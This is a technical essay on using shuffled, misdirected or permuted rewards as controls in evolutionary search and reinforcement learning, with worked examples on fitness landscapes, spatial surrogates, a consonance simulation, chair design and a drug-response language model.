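The table below compares a hill on a ring of 12 sites with one shuffle of the same rewards.

| | Hill | One shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards around the ring | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 9, 4, 7, 12, 3, 1, 8, 5, 2, 11, 6, 10 |
| Local peaks | 1 | 4 |
| Correlation between neighbours | 0.85 | −0.17 |
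| Correlation between reward and distance from the best site | −0.99 | 0.04 |

More peaks make it harder for a search to use what it has found. Whitley describes an algorithm by Christensen and Oppacher that minimises a function on a line. If a point scores below the median, the algorithm tries its neighbour; otherwise it jumps to a random new point. It beats random search if the function has, on average, at least six points per local extreme. After a shuffle, a third of the points are peaks and a third are valleys, so there are only 1.5 points per extreme.

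As a search space gains dimensions, peaks make up a smaller share of the candidates, but their total number grows. With 20 on-off switches, each candidate has 20 neighbours, so 1 in 21 candidates is a peak, or about 50,000 out of a million. A climber soon gets stuck on one of them. For a climber that always moves to its best neighbour on a large random landscape, *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes* (2015) gives the probability of taking exactly ℓ steps as ℓ/(ℓ + 1)!, which implies an average of 1.7 steps. A climber that accepts any improvement at random takes about ln L + 0.099 steps with L switches, according to *Phase transition in random adaptive walks on correlated fitness landscapes* (2014), or about seven steps with 1,000 switches. With the same number of switches on a smooth hill, where each switch has one right position, a climber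 from a random start would take about 500 steps. An evolutionary run on a frozen shuffle should therefore improve its shuffled score quickly at first and then hardly at all.

These results depend only on the rank order of the rewards. *Evolutionary accessibility of modular fitness landscapes* (Schmiegelt and Krug, 2013) therefore treats independent random fitness values as a random ranking of the candidates. If an optimiser uses only ranks and there are no ties, a frozen random reward from any continuous distribution is statistically as good a control as a frozen shuffle. If many rewards are tied, as when wrong answers score 0 and correct answers score 1, the landscape has plateaus and the peak formula no longer applies.

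True rewards rarely have a single peak either. Schmiegelt and Krug also analyse landscapes in which the switches form separate blocks, each adding a random contribution to fitness. With 12 switches, the expected number of peaks is 1 if every switch contributes separately, 16 for blocks of three and 315 if all 12 form one block. The last case is already a random landscape, so shuffling it would change nothing important. A small structure effect may therefore mean that the true reward had little usable structure, so the experimenter should measure the true landscape as well as the shuffled one.

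Landscape autocorrelation is one such measure. *Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality* (2007) credits it to Weinberger and defines it along a random walk s_0, s_1, … from neighbour to neighbour:

$$\rho(k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(s_t) f(s_{t+k})] - \mathbb{E}[f(s_t)]\,\mathbb{E}[f(s_{t+k})]}{\mathrm{var}(f(s_t))}, \qquad \tau = -\frac{1}{\ln \rho(1)} .$$

Here k is the number of steps between two points of the walk, and τ, the correlation length, is larger for smoother landscapes. The hill in the table has ρ(1) = 0.85 and a correlation length of about six steps. After a shuffle of N rewards, the correlation between neighbours averages −1/(N − 1), which is −0.09 on the ring and practically zero on the grid. This measure also works for spaces too large to list, because the experimenter can walk through them once and record both the true and the shuffled reward at each step.

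Fitness-distance correlation, which Forrest and Jones (1995) introduced, instead measures whether rewards rise toward the best candidate. It is the ordinary correlation between a candidate's reward and its distance from the nearest optimum, so calculating it requires knowing the optimum. *Defining Locality in Genetic Programming to Predict Performance*, by Galván-López, McDermott and colleagues, gives the usual interpretation, in which a problem is easy at −0.15 or below, misleading at 0.15 or above, and difficult in between. A reasonably large shuffled landscape falls in the difficult class. On very small ones, the average correlation is somewhat negative (−0.24 on the ring of 12) because the highest reward is always at distance zero.

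A misleading reward can reverse the expected result of the control. Galván-López and colleagues relay Rothlauf's argument that an encoding which scatters similar candidates makes an easy problem harder. It makes a misleading problem less hard, because the search becomes more random and no longer heads the wrong way. Shuffling the reward should have the same effect. If a proxy leads the search away from what people want, the shuffled run may produce better results than the true run, and the negative structure effect would be a real finding about the proxy.

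The distance used in this measure has to match the way the optimiser moves. Altenberg (1997) examines a function on strings of zeros and ones whose value falls with the number of changes between 0 and 1 along the string. A string's fitness is unrelated to the number of positions in which it differs from the optimum. Yet a genetic algorithm that recombines strings at a single cut finds the optimum after sampling between a thousandth and a billionth of the space. When the distance is based on recombination, the correlation predicts this success. A correlation near zero for the true reward is therefore poor evidence that the reward has no structure for a shuffle to destroy.

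### Redrawn shuffles and random drift

With a redrawn shuffle, the prediction for policy gradients comes from a short proof. Take any group of n answers with advantages A_1, …, A_n that add up to zero, and write g_i for ∇_θ log p_θ(x_i | prompt), the direction that makes answer i more probable. The shuffled update is the sum of A_π(i) g_i. Under a uniform permutation, each answer is equally likely to receive any of the n advantages, so

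$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_{\pi(i)}\, g_i\Big] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_j\Big) = 0 .$$

This holds for every sampled group separately, whatever the answers are. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for random rewards by noting that every model has the same expected reward, so no change to the model can raise it. Clipping, a common limit on how far one batch of answers can move the model, is an exception that matters for language models.

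The proof requires centred advantages. With raw rewards, the average over permutations would be r̄ times the sum of the g_i. Over many groups, this average points along the true gradient at 1/n of its usual strength, because each answer keeps its own reward in one of every n shuffles on average. A control with eight answers per prompt would therefore still learn at an eighth of the true rate. Subtracting the group mean removes this remaining signal exactly.

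The average update is zero, but individual updates are not. Let s² be the variance of the advantages within the group, which is 1 after division by the standard deviation, and let ḡ be the mean of the g_i. The expected squared length of the shuffled update is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big\|\sum_i A_{\pi(i)}\, g_i\Big\|^2 = \frac{n\,s^2}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|g_i - \bar g\|^2 .$$

It is zero only if all the rewards are equal or all the answers move the weights in the same direction. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that, with coin-flip rewards, an answer's advantage is distributed symmetrically around zero and its expected square is at least 1 − 2^(1−n) for n answers, or 0.992 for eight.

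The weights therefore drift. If updates have a typical length ℓ and no preferred direction, the distance from the starting point after T updates is about ℓ√T, whereas identical updates would cover ℓT. After 400 updates, these distances are about 20ℓ and 400ℓ. If the experiment penalises moving away from the original model, the penalty still pushes consistently back towards that model and limits the drift.

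Performance can change on average even when the average change in the weights is zero. Near a well-trained model, performance tends to fall in both directions, and if a step in one direction would raise it, the opposite step would usually lower it by more. The presence effect should therefore be negative, and more strongly so at higher learning rates. It may be close to zero if the updates are small.

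Kim and Barke (2026) show how much variance can matter in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated training with two methods that had the same expected updates. The first sampled answers from the model as usual. The second sampled from a distorted version of the model that almost never produced the best answers, and gave those answers enormous weight when they did appear. With 16 samples per update, more than 80% of 256 runs with the second method ended with a reward below 0.9, while every run with the first method reached at least 0.9. With 256 samples per update, 5.5% of the runs with the second method still ended below 0.9. The expected update alone therefore does not determine where training ends, although these runs used true rewards and so did not test a shuffle.

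The zero average may also disappear if the optimiser rescales its updates. In the earlier group with two correct answers out of eight, consider a weight that affects only one answer. Under the shuffle, that answer gets an advantage of +1.73 a quarter of the time and −0.58 otherwise, which averages to zero. If the optimiser used only the sign of the update, it would take one step up for every three steps down. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each update by a running estimate of its size, and its first step is essentially a sign step. The bias still carries no information about which answers are correct, but it can move the model further than the simple theory predicts.

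In evolutionary search, the counterpart of weight drift is genetic drift, the random change in how common a trait is. Suppose an algorithm keeps the better half of a population of N candidates and gives each survivor two offspring. If a redrawn shuffle decides which half is "better", every candidate is equally likely to survive. Apart from mutation, a trait held by a share p of the population keeps that share on average in the next generation, but the actual share varies with variance p(1 − p)/(N − 1). As a result, p(1 − p), a measure of diversity, is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/(N − 1) each generation. With 100 candidates, this diversity halves in about 68 generations.

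Stronger selection speeds up the loss of diversity even though the shuffled scores are unrelated to true fitness. If only the top tenth survive and each has ten offspring, the variance in offspring number is nine times as large, and the population of 100 loses half its diversity in about seven generations. The shuffle does not change selection intensity, which is the selected parents' average lead over the population in standard deviations of fitness. If fitness is normally distributed and the top half are selected, the parents still lead by 0.80 standard deviations in shuffled fitness, but their expected lead in true fitness is zero. Without mutation, one founder's descendants eventually make up the whole population. Mutation makes the surviving lines change at random, and if most mutations are harmful, a population that started from a good solution gets worse.

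If every candidate had the same number of offspring, the population would keep much more of its initial variety. The difference between this baseline and the shuffled run is a presence effect, and it may be large in an experiment that measures variety. Neutral population models, in which chance determines ancestry, describe this loss of variety in more detail.

### Where the predictions fail

A flexible learner can memorise a frozen shuffle. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts with four answers each, and the shuffle marks one answer per prompt as correct. A learner that remembers which answers it has tried finds the marked one after 2.5 attempts on average, as the search-time formula gives for one good candidate in four. It can then repeat that answer on every later pass through the data, so its training reward rises from 25% to 100%. On new prompts with true labels, it still scores 25%. The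 No Free Lunch theorem still holds because it counts each combination of prompt and answer only once, whereas training rewards the remembered answer repeatedly.

Training reward can rise under a frozen shuffle through memorisation, so a rise does not prove a leak. The experimenter can distinguish memorisation from a leak by testing on new prompts or by redrawing the shuffle at every pass. Memorisation may also do more damage than drift, because the updates for a repeated prompt keep pointing towards the same wrong answer and add up instead of partly cancelling. Frozen and redrawn shuffles can therefore produce different presence effects even if their updates are equally large.

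Choosing the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training) makes noise look like a gain. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 500 test questions correctly, and training does not change that chance. Each accuracy measurement has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If the researcher measures 20 checkpoints and reports the highest score, the expected result is about 54% instead of 50%.

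Drift adds to this. If performance wanders without a trend and its final value has a standard deviation of 3 points across runs, the highest point in a run averages up to 2.4 points above the start. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on a separate set of questions removes the gain from measurement error but not the gain from drift, because that checkpoint may really be better. Choosing it uses the true measure to select among randomly altered models, which restores to the control the information that the shuffle removed. Reporting every run at a step fixed in advance avoids both problems. If the researcher has to choose a checkpoint, each arm needs the same number of measurements to choose from, so the untrained model must be measured repeatedly too.

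## Shuffling rewards over space and time

The theory so far concerns a complete shuffle, which keeps the reward values but discards their arrangement. When rewards form a map that agents move across, or a series over time, an experimenter can also use milder operations that keep part of the arrangement. Spatial operations require a reward with a spatial layout, which many rewards computed from pictures lack.

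### Whole-image scores and maps of local scores

ASAL, the search method behind the caterpillar example, uses CLIP as its objective in three ways. It can search for a simulation that matches a phrase, or a list of phrases at set times. It can search for one that keeps producing new sights, by comparing each frame with the most similar earlier frame and selecting for low average similarity. Or it can collect a set of simulations, each as different as possible from its nearest neighbour in the set. In all three, Kumar and colleagues give CLIP a rendering of the whole world and get back one vector per frame. *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence*, which reuses this scoring, resizes the frame to 224 by 224 pixels if necessary and embeds it once. The resulting score is a single number that does not record where in the picture the caterpillar is.

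Later systems keep this arrangement. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) adds a second model that takes the simulation as input and generates the next target phrase, but CLIP still scores whole frames. *ZapGPT* produces a spatial map, a 5 by 5 or 10 by 10 grid of arrows that push 50 simulated cells around a square, but the vision-language model scores only the final picture. Shuffling the arrows would scramble the system's output without changing the reward function.

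One could make a map of rewards by cutting each frame into tiles and scoring each tile against the phrase. Agents could then move towards tiles that look more like a caterpillar, or build on them. Shuffling the map would test whether the layout of the scores guides the agents. The small example below is invented, because the closest published experiment uses a map of musical pitches instead of image-text scores.

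Suppose a frame has 16 tiles, with similarity scores rescaled to run from 0 to 9. The left grid shows the scores as CLIP might give them, the middle one a shuffle of all 16 cells, and the right one a shuffle of the four 2-by-2 blocks:

$$
\underset{\text{original}}{\begin{pmatrix} 7&8&6&3\\ 8&9&7&4\\ 6&7&5&2\\ 3&4&1&0 \end{pmatrix}}
\qquad
\underset{\text{cells shuffled}}{\begin{pmatrix} 8&7&4&1\\ 3&7&6&0\\ 4&2&5&8\\ 9&6&3&7 \end{pmatrix}}
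\qquad
\underset{\text{blocks shuffled}}{\begin{pmatrix} 5&2&7&8\\ 1&0&8&9\\ 6&3&6&7\\ 7&4&3&4 \end{pmatrix}}
$$

Moran's I, a standard measure in geography, summarises how similar neighbouring cells are. It is the two-dimensional relative of the landscape autocorrelation along a walk. For N cells with rewards r_i, mean r̄, and P pairs of neighbours,

$$I = \frac{N}{P}\;\frac{\sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j}(r_i-\bar r)(r_j-\bar r)}{\sum_{i}(r_i-\bar r)^2}.$$

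N is 16, and P is 24 if cells that share a side count as neighbours. All three grids contain the same numbers, so the mean is always 5 and the sum of squared deviations is always 108. Only the sum over neighbours differs. For the original grid, this sum is 100, so I = (16/24) × (100/108) ≈ 0.62. After the cell shuffle, the sum is −1 and I falls to −0.01. After the block shuffle, the sum is 67 and I is 0.41.

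Over all possible cell shuffles, I averages −0.07, with a standard deviation of about 0.19 for these numbers. A single shuffle of such a small map can therefore look moderately smooth by chance. On a 64-by-64 map whose edges wrap around, the standard deviation is about 0.01, so even a value of 0.05 would suggest that the shuffle left some smoothness behind.

### From full permutation to rotation

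Fully permuting the cells is the most destructive operation, and on a wrapped grid it turns about one cell in five into a local peak. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) describes 16 agents searching a 101-by-101 grid for the best cell over 15 rounds, each seeing what three others do. Together they can try at most 240 of the 10,201 cells, so if an experimenter permuted the map, they would find the best cell in at most 2.4% of runs, however well they cooperated.

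Block permutation cuts the map into blocks and rearranges them. In the example, 16 of the 24 neighbouring pairs lie inside a block and stay together, so Moran's I falls by only a third. However, rearranging the blocks creates abrupt jumps in reward where they meet. No two neighbours in the original grid differ by more than 4, but the block shuffle puts a 0 next to an 8. Bigger blocks create fewer jumps but allow fewer arrangements, and four blocks allow only 24. The experimenter can instead shuffle the cells inside each block and leave the blocks in place, which keeps the map's coarse direction but removes its fine smoothness.

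Phase randomisation avoids the cliffs. It comes from time-series analysis. *Testing for nonlinearity in time series* (Theiler, Eubank and colleagues, 1992) proposed comparing measured data with artificial "surrogate" series that share chosen properties with it. If a statistic differs clearly between the data and the surrogates, the data must contain something beyond those properties. Theiler and colleagues tried the method on measurements of superfluids, brain waves and sunspots.

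A Fourier transform writes a series as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). Phase randomisation keeps the amplitudes, draws new phases at random, and adds the waves up again. The amplitudes alone determine the autocorrelation, so the new series is as smooth as the old one but has its peaks elsewhere. The same method works on a map if the transform is two-dimensional.

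The histogram does not survive, however. Adding many waves with random phases tends to produce a bell curve whatever the original looked like. A map with a few bright tiles and zeros elsewhere would become gently rolling country, partly below zero, and an optimiser that responds to the size of rewards would receive a quite different signal. An early remedy reshapes the data to a bell curve first, randomises the phases, and then puts the original values back in the new rank order. Schreiber and Schmitz, in *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests* (1996), showed that this adjustment can leave the autocorrelation wrong, so that the test reports nonlinearity where there is none. They proposed repeating two corrections in turn, and *Surrogate time series* gives the steps:

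1. Start from a plain random shuffle of the values.
2. Take the Fourier transform, replace its amplitudes with those of the original data, keep the phases, and transform back.
3. Replace the resulting numbers with the original values in the same rank order, so that the highest number becomes the highest original value, and so on.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the series stops changing.

The last two steps generally produce slightly different series, one with exactly the right amplitudes and one with exactly the right values. The series with the right values is better for a reward control, because the control is meant to give the optimiser the same rewards.

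Fourier methods also treat the data as one period of a repeating signal. This suits a simulated world whose edges wrap around, but not a reward that climbs from 0.2 to 0.8 during training, because joining the end to the beginning creates a sudden drop of 0.6. According to *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods*, which documents a software package for such tests, this kind of mismatch can add spikes to the surrogates and make them less predictable. *Interdisciplinary application of nonlinear time series methods* describes an alternative that shuffles the values directly while preserving the ordinary autocovariances. The title of another paper, *Test your surrogate data before you test for nonlinearity*, is good advice whatever the method. For a reward map, that means computing the surrogate's histogram and Moran's I before starting the run.

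The mildest operations move the map as a whole. Rotating, reflecting or sliding it changes where the hills are but keeps their number, their shapes and the histogram. Neuroscientists have developed this approach furthest, with spin tests. To judge whether two maps of the cortex resemble each other more than chance would allow, they inflate the surface of the brain into a sphere, rotate one map by a random angle and recompute the correlation, typically a thousand times or more. Two unrelated maps can correlate quite strongly just because both are smooth, and the rotations measure how strongly. Some rotations move data onto the part of the sphere that has no cortex, and the analyst has to decide what to do with those data.

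A flat square map has only seven rotations and reflections besides the original, and they can be misleading controls. In the constructed example, a half turn gives a map that correlates at −0.46 with the original, so an agent following it would head partly the wrong way. Reflection across the main diagonal swaps only a 1 and a 2, which leaves a correlation of 0.99 and makes the reflected map worthless as a control. If the world wraps around, sliding the map by a random offset is better, because there are as many offsets as cells and the correlation with the true map, averaged over all offsets including zero, is exactly zero. Any single offset can still give a high or low correlation, so the experimenter should report the correlation for the offset used.

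| Operation | Histogram | Autocorrelation | Block edges | Position of high rewards | Moran's I in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | Original | None | Original | 0.62 |
| Full cell permutation | Exact | Lost | None, since every cell moves separately | Lost | −0.01 |
| Block permutation | Exact | Kept inside blocks | New cliffs between blocks | Kept only relative to the block | 0.41 |
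| Phase randomisation | Tends to a bell curve | Exact if the map wraps | None | Lost | Not computed |
| Iterative version | Exact | Close | None | Lost | Not computed |
| Rotation or reflection | Exact | Exact, though directions turn with the map | None | Moved as a whole | 0.62 |

### Damage that the shuffle adds

The cliffs in reward at the edges of shuffled blocks may change the result by themselves. Image recognition research has the same problem. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cut photographs into square patches and shuffled them to test how much image classifiers rely on shape. But the shuffling also created straight edges where patches met.

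To estimate the effect of the lines, they made a second set of pictures. They shuffled the patches, copied a two-pixel-wide strip along each patch boundary, and laid these strips over the original photograph. These pictures contain the grid lines but keep the objects in one piece. The table gives accuracy relative to intact photographs for an 8-by-8 grid. The last column gives the share of the total loss that occurs with the lines alone.

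| Classifier | Grid lines only | Patches shuffled | Share of the loss that the lines produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.540 | 0.069 | 49% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.554 | 0.344 | 68% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.911 | 0.347 | 14% |

Burgert and colleagues correctly conclude that the lines cannot explain the whole loss for any of the three classifiers. But for the ResNet with modern training, the lines alone produce two thirds of the loss, and with a 4-by-4 grid they produce four fifths (0.870 with lines, 0.837 with shuffled patches). These shares may be somewhat too high because, as the paper notes, the lines also interrupt the outlines of objects.

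A reward map needs the same check. An experimenter can copy the cells along the block edges from the block-shuffled map into the true map, which adds the cliffs but leaves the hills in place. If agents do badly on that map too, the cliffs explain part of the block shuffle's effect.

Shuffling coarse patches of the picture before CLIP scores it would be a weak control for ASAL, which scores whole images and so has no map to permute. In Burgert and colleagues' experiments with photographs, a CLIP-based classifier kept 96% of its accuracy when they shuffled a 3-by-3 grid of patches and 76% with a 6-by-6 grid. A coarse shuffle would therefore leave much of the score's content intact, and a search that still succeeded would show very little.

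### A shuffled map of consonance

*Conchordal* (Takahashi, 2026) reports the published experiment closest to the constructed one. Conchordal is a program for composing music in which simulated voices move through a landscape of pitches whose height is a consonance score. The score, computed from a model of hearing, rewards tones whose overtones line up and penalises tones that beat roughly against each other. In the main experiment, 24 voices share two octaves on either side of a steady drone at 220 Hz, divided into steps of 3 cents (100 cents make a semitone). Each voice proposes small changes of pitch and mostly keeps those that raise its score. The score also penalises crowding, so that the voices do not all collapse onto one note.

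Takahashi added the control because the test is circular, since every measure inside the simulation comes from the same model of hearing that supplies the objective. The control is a frozen shuffle, which permutes the consonance scores over the pitch steps once per run and keeps that permutation throughout. Another version moves the voices at random without using the scores.

The main outcome is the entropy of the intervals between voices, which is low if a few intervals dominate and reaches 5.48 nats if all are equally common. It averaged 2.013 nats with the true landscape, 4.416 with the shuffled one and 4.961 with random wandering. The structure effect is −2.40 nats and the presence effect is −0.55, where negative numbers mean more order. About four fifths of the overall gain in order depends on the arrangement of the scores. The presence effect also includes any effect of the crowding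 penalty, which applies to voices on the shuffled landscape but not to wandering voices.

Takahashi concludes that structured harmony requires a coherent gradient, and not merely a fitness signal. The experiment is better evidence that a fitness signal is not enough than that a coherent gradient is required. A full permutation makes the landscape rough, so voices can no longer climb it step by step, and it also moves the highest scores to arbitrary pitches. Even if every voice had reached the best places on the shuffled landscape, those places would still be scattered over the pitch range, and the intervals between them could be as disordered as the ones Takahashi measured. We therefore cannot tell from the rise in entropy whether the voices got stuck or reached the highest scores.

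Scrambling over time creates the same ambiguity. In another experiment, Takahashi drove simulated oscillators with a steady beat of two pulses a second and compared this with a drive that had the same cycle length and strength but jumped to a random phase at each new cycle. On a scale from 0 to 1, alignment with the steady beat was 0.998 under the steady drive, 0.166 under the scrambled drive and 0.005 with no drive. Takahashi measured all three against the steady beat to test for stable alignment, but oscillators that followed every jump of the scrambled drive perfectly would also have scored low. The scrambling removed both the drive's continuity and its agreement with the steady beat.

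### Rewards that are smooth but misdirected

Smoothness and aim come apart if the experimenter adds a run with a misdirected reward, which keeps the smoothness but not the aim. The structure effect then splits in two:

$$Y_{\text{true}} - Y_{\text{shuffled}} = \underbrace{(Y_{\text{true}} - Y_{\text{misdirected}})}_{\text{aim}} + \underbrace{(Y_{\text{misdirected}} - Y_{\text{shuffled}})}_{\text{smoothness without aim}} .$$

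The last term can be negative, because an optimiser that efficiently maximises the wrong objective may end up further from the goal than one that gets stuck near its starting point.

A phase-randomised or rotated map can serve as a misdirected reward. For the consonance landscape, one could draw a smooth curve with hills at arbitrary pitches. The entropy of intervals would then be a poor outcome measure, because voices that gathered on a few arbitrary hills would also have low entropy. Takahashi reports a more suitable measure, the closeness of the intervals to simple frequency ratios, which averaged 0.366 with the true landscape and 0.115 with random wandering. If entropy fell under a smooth, misdirected landscape but this closeness stayed near 0.115, the conclusion would be that a smooth reward is enough to produce order, but that harmony requires a reward aimed at consonance.

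An exhaustive search does not need smoothness, because it finds the highest score however the scores are arranged. Kumar and colleagues ran one when they looked for open-ended relatives of Conway's Game of Life, scoring all 262,144 rules in the family. A full permutation of those scores would therefore remove only the objective's aim. Kumar and colleagues report that the Game of Life ranks in the top 5% of their measure. A random permutation would put it there one time in twenty, so this result alone is modest evidence that the measure captures something people recognise.

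In the same paper, Kumar and colleagues ran something close to a misdirected control. They repeated the search for varied simulations with CLIP replaced by DINOv2, a network trained on images without text, or by a simple comparison of pixels. The pixel version still pushes the simulations apart in a measurable, gradual way, but the differences it rewards have less to do with what people see. Judging by eye, they found CLIP slightly better than DINOv2 and both clearly better than pixels. This suggests that the kind of difference the objective rewards matters, beyond the pressure to be different, though judging by eye doesn't measure how much.

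Kamath, Zhao and colleagues made the distinction explicit in *The Gopher Grounds* (2022), calling the two properties order and alignment. A fitness function has order if its layout has regularities, such as similar candidates having similar fitness, and alignment if it favours the set of candidates the experimenter wants. They evolved traps for simulated gophers. Each trap has nine free tiles, which can hold wires, laser emitters or bare floor, and there are about 4 × 10^17 possible traps. They studied the traps' lethality, which is the chance that a trap kills a gopher, and their coherence, which is the number of properly joined connections per occupied tile. For each fitness function they ran a genetic algorithm 1,000 times, with 20 traps over 10,000 generations.

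To get order without alignment, Kamath and colleagues chose a random trap as the target and based fitness on how many tiles a candidate shared with it. The resulting traps were no more lethal or coherent than traps drawn at random, and neither were traps from a run with random fitness. They take this as evidence against the view that local clustering of fitness is enough for evolution to beat blind search.

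The conclusion is sound, but the experiment could hardly have come out otherwise. If each run has its own random target and evolution reaches it, the result is a copy of a random trap, which must be as harmless as random traps usually are. The printed formula raises a further doubt because it counts the tiles that differ from the target, so selecting for high values would drive traps away from it. With 91 options per tile, a random trap matches the target on an average of only 0.1 tiles, so almost every trap would start with nearly the maximum fitness and evolution could barely increase it.

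A more convincing comparison in the same paper uses each property as the misdirected control for the other. When Kamath and colleagues selected for lethality, at least 40% of traps reached the maximum, typically after about a hundred generations, so the optimiser was clearly working. Yet coherence stayed close to its level in random traps, apart from the one or two connections that any functioning trap needs. Anyone who runs a misdirected control should also report the score on the misdirected reward itself, which shows whether that reward was learnable in practice.

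### Misdirected rewards for human designers

People respond to misdirected rewards differently from a genetic algorithm because they already know what they are trying to make. In *Designing Rewards for Rewarding Designs*, 353 people designed chairs on a screen by adjusting 21 features such as leg type, width and colour. Each was told to make chairs that were "cheerful", "dependable" or "unique". After a practice round, they designed for five minutes without feedback, then for another five minutes in which they saw a score from 0 to 100 after every change.

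About half of the participants got a score aligned with the goal. To build it, the researchers had collected chairs from 120 other people and fitted a probability distribution to each feature for each goal. They scored a new chair by how probable it was under those distributions. The rest of the participants got the misdirected score, which had the same mathematical form but used random settings that differed for each person. The two kinds of score were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05).

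With a score on the screen, people made about 25 more changes than in the round before and spent less time on each. The average score rose by 19.12 points with the aligned reward and by 9.64 with the misdirected one. The second number is hard to interpret because the researchers scored both groups' earlier chairs with the aligned reward, and the later ones with whichever reward the person saw. The 9.64 figure therefore compares scores on two different scales, which may account for part of the gap.

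The researchers made a cleaner comparison by applying the aligned score to the chairs that people had made under the misdirected one. These chairs were also better than those from the round without feedback (p < 0.001). The researchers infer that people were not misled by the misdirected score and kept working towards the goal they had been given. Practice could also explain the improvement, since everyone did the scored round last and no group did a third round without a score. A genetic algorithm selects designs only by their fitness, so it has no separate goal to follow when the score is misdirected. The result is therefore better evidence about people than about optimisers in general.

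People who received the aligned score found it more helpful than others found the misdirected one, but only for cheerful and dependable chairs. For unique chairs, the two scores got similar ratings (p = 0.58 for usefulness), although a model had learned the aligned score from 206 relevant designs and the misdirected score had random settings. The misdirected control thus showed that the aligned score was a weak proxy for "unique". The paper explains that the aligned score rewards resemblance to what others had made, which suits a goal people agree about but works against the goal of being different.

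## Breaking the match between a reward and its meaning

A reward with no layout in space or time still refers to something, such as the correct answer to a question or the measured effect of a drug. A semantic shuffle breaks only this reference, by giving the optimiser labels that belong to a different prompt or candidate. The labels are still valid, and they arrive in the usual format and as often as before.

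Experimenters often break the match by shuffling the answer key instead of the rewards. Suppose prompt i has the correct label y_i. The model would normally earn a reward when its answer matches y_i, but in the control it earns one when its answer matches y_π(i), where π is the shuffle. The prompt then carries no information about the rewarded label, but the label frequencies are unchanged. If a share q_k of all labels are k, the answer k earns a reward with probability q_k whatever the prompt, so a model can learn the best strategy, which is always to give the most common label. This differs from shuffling rewards within a group and redrawing the shuffle each time, which makes the average update zero.

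Rewards for language models are often the sum of several terms, and an experimenter can shuffle one term while leaving the others intact. Doing this hurt a model of drug responses, but a similar shuffle did not hurt an agent in a text game.

### Permuted pathway labels

In PertMind, the drug-response model of Wu and colleagues, the permuted labels affected only one of three reward terms. Each prompt names a cell line, a drug and a gene, and adds facts from biological databases and results from other cell lines. The model predicts whether the gene's activity rises, falls or stays the same. The correct answers come from Tahoe-100M, a public collection of about 100 million single-cell profiles.

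The prompt also lists up to three pathways, which are groups of genes that take part in the same process. The model first predicts a direction for each pathway, then writes an explanation, and gives its answer for the gene last. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{gene}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{pathway}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{format}} .$$

R_gene is 1 if the answer for the gene is correct and 0 otherwise. R_format is 1 if the response contains all the required fields, uses only permitted labels and has exactly one final answer. R_pathway is the share of pathway directions that the model predicts correctly:

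$$R_{\text{pathway}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{P} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_P = y_P],$$

where the sum runs over the K listed pathways whose direction is clear from the data. If there are none, the term is zero. Wu and colleagues compute each pathway's direction from its other genes, so that the label does not give away the answer for the gene in question. The two small terms add at most 0.20, so a response with the wrong gene answer always scores below one with the right answer.

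Four versions of the model started from the same supervised model and went through reinforcement learning. All of them kept the format check.

| Version | Pathways in the prompt | Gene reward | Pathway reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene only | No | True | None |
| Prompt only | Yes | True | None |
| Shuffled pathways | Yes | True | Permuted labels |
| Full PertMind | Yes | True | True labels |

Wu and colleagues tested these versions, the supervised model and the untrained base model on five cell lines that were absent from training. The two tasks were detecting whether a gene changes and predicting the direction of the change. The scores are plotted, and the text describes their order. Supervised training improved substantially on the base model, and the gene reward added a modest further gain. Listing the pathways without rewarding predictions about them gave no improvement over the gene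 reward alone. The full reward gave the best results, and the shuffled version scored below the supervised model it had started from.

The prompt-only version is the right baseline for the shuffle because the two differ only in the pathway reward. The structure effect of the pathway labels is clearly positive, and the presence effect is negative if the prompt-only version roughly matched the gene-only one. Wu and colleagues conclude that the pathway reward helps because it agrees with the biology, rather than because it adds more reward or more structure to the output. The order of the scores supports this conclusion, though the scores have no error bars.

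The pathway term could undo the benefit of the gene reward despite its weight of 0.15, because the weight matters only when the gene reward also varies. PertMind learns from groups of eight responses and calculates each advantage by dividing the reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of the eight gene answers are correct, three responses match the only scored pathway label, and the two kinds of success are unrelated. The pathway term then contributes about 2% of the variance in reward. If all eight gene answers are correct, it contributes all of the variance. The three matching responses then receive rewards of 1.20 and the other five receive 1.05, which gives advantages of +1.29 and −0.77. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages.

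*Shop-R1* shows that shifting and rescaling every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, so the weight of 0.15 cancels out. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* tested this with a reward for predicting the next observation, at weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. In groups where every attempt failed, the largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2. The agent's success rate fell to 1% or less at all three weights. A shuffled term can therefore add a lot of misinformation even when its weight is small, especially on prompts that the model always solves or never solves.

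PertMind's output format may add to the damage, because the model writes its pathway predictions before its gene answer. Rewarding wrong pathway directions therefore leads it to base that answer on wrong premises. The permuted labels also reward predicting the most common direction, and the model could start doing the same for the gene. Training makes three passes over the data, so if Wu and colleagues permuted the labels only once, the model had some chance to memorise the wrong ones. A drop in accuracy alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Knowing how often the shuffled version predicted each direction, and how well its predictions matched its own permuted labels, would help.

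Permuting labels across the whole training set removes information about both a drug's general effect and its effect on a particular cell line. If permuting them only among cell lines that received the same drug harmed performance as much, that would show that the model depends on having the correct label for each cell line.

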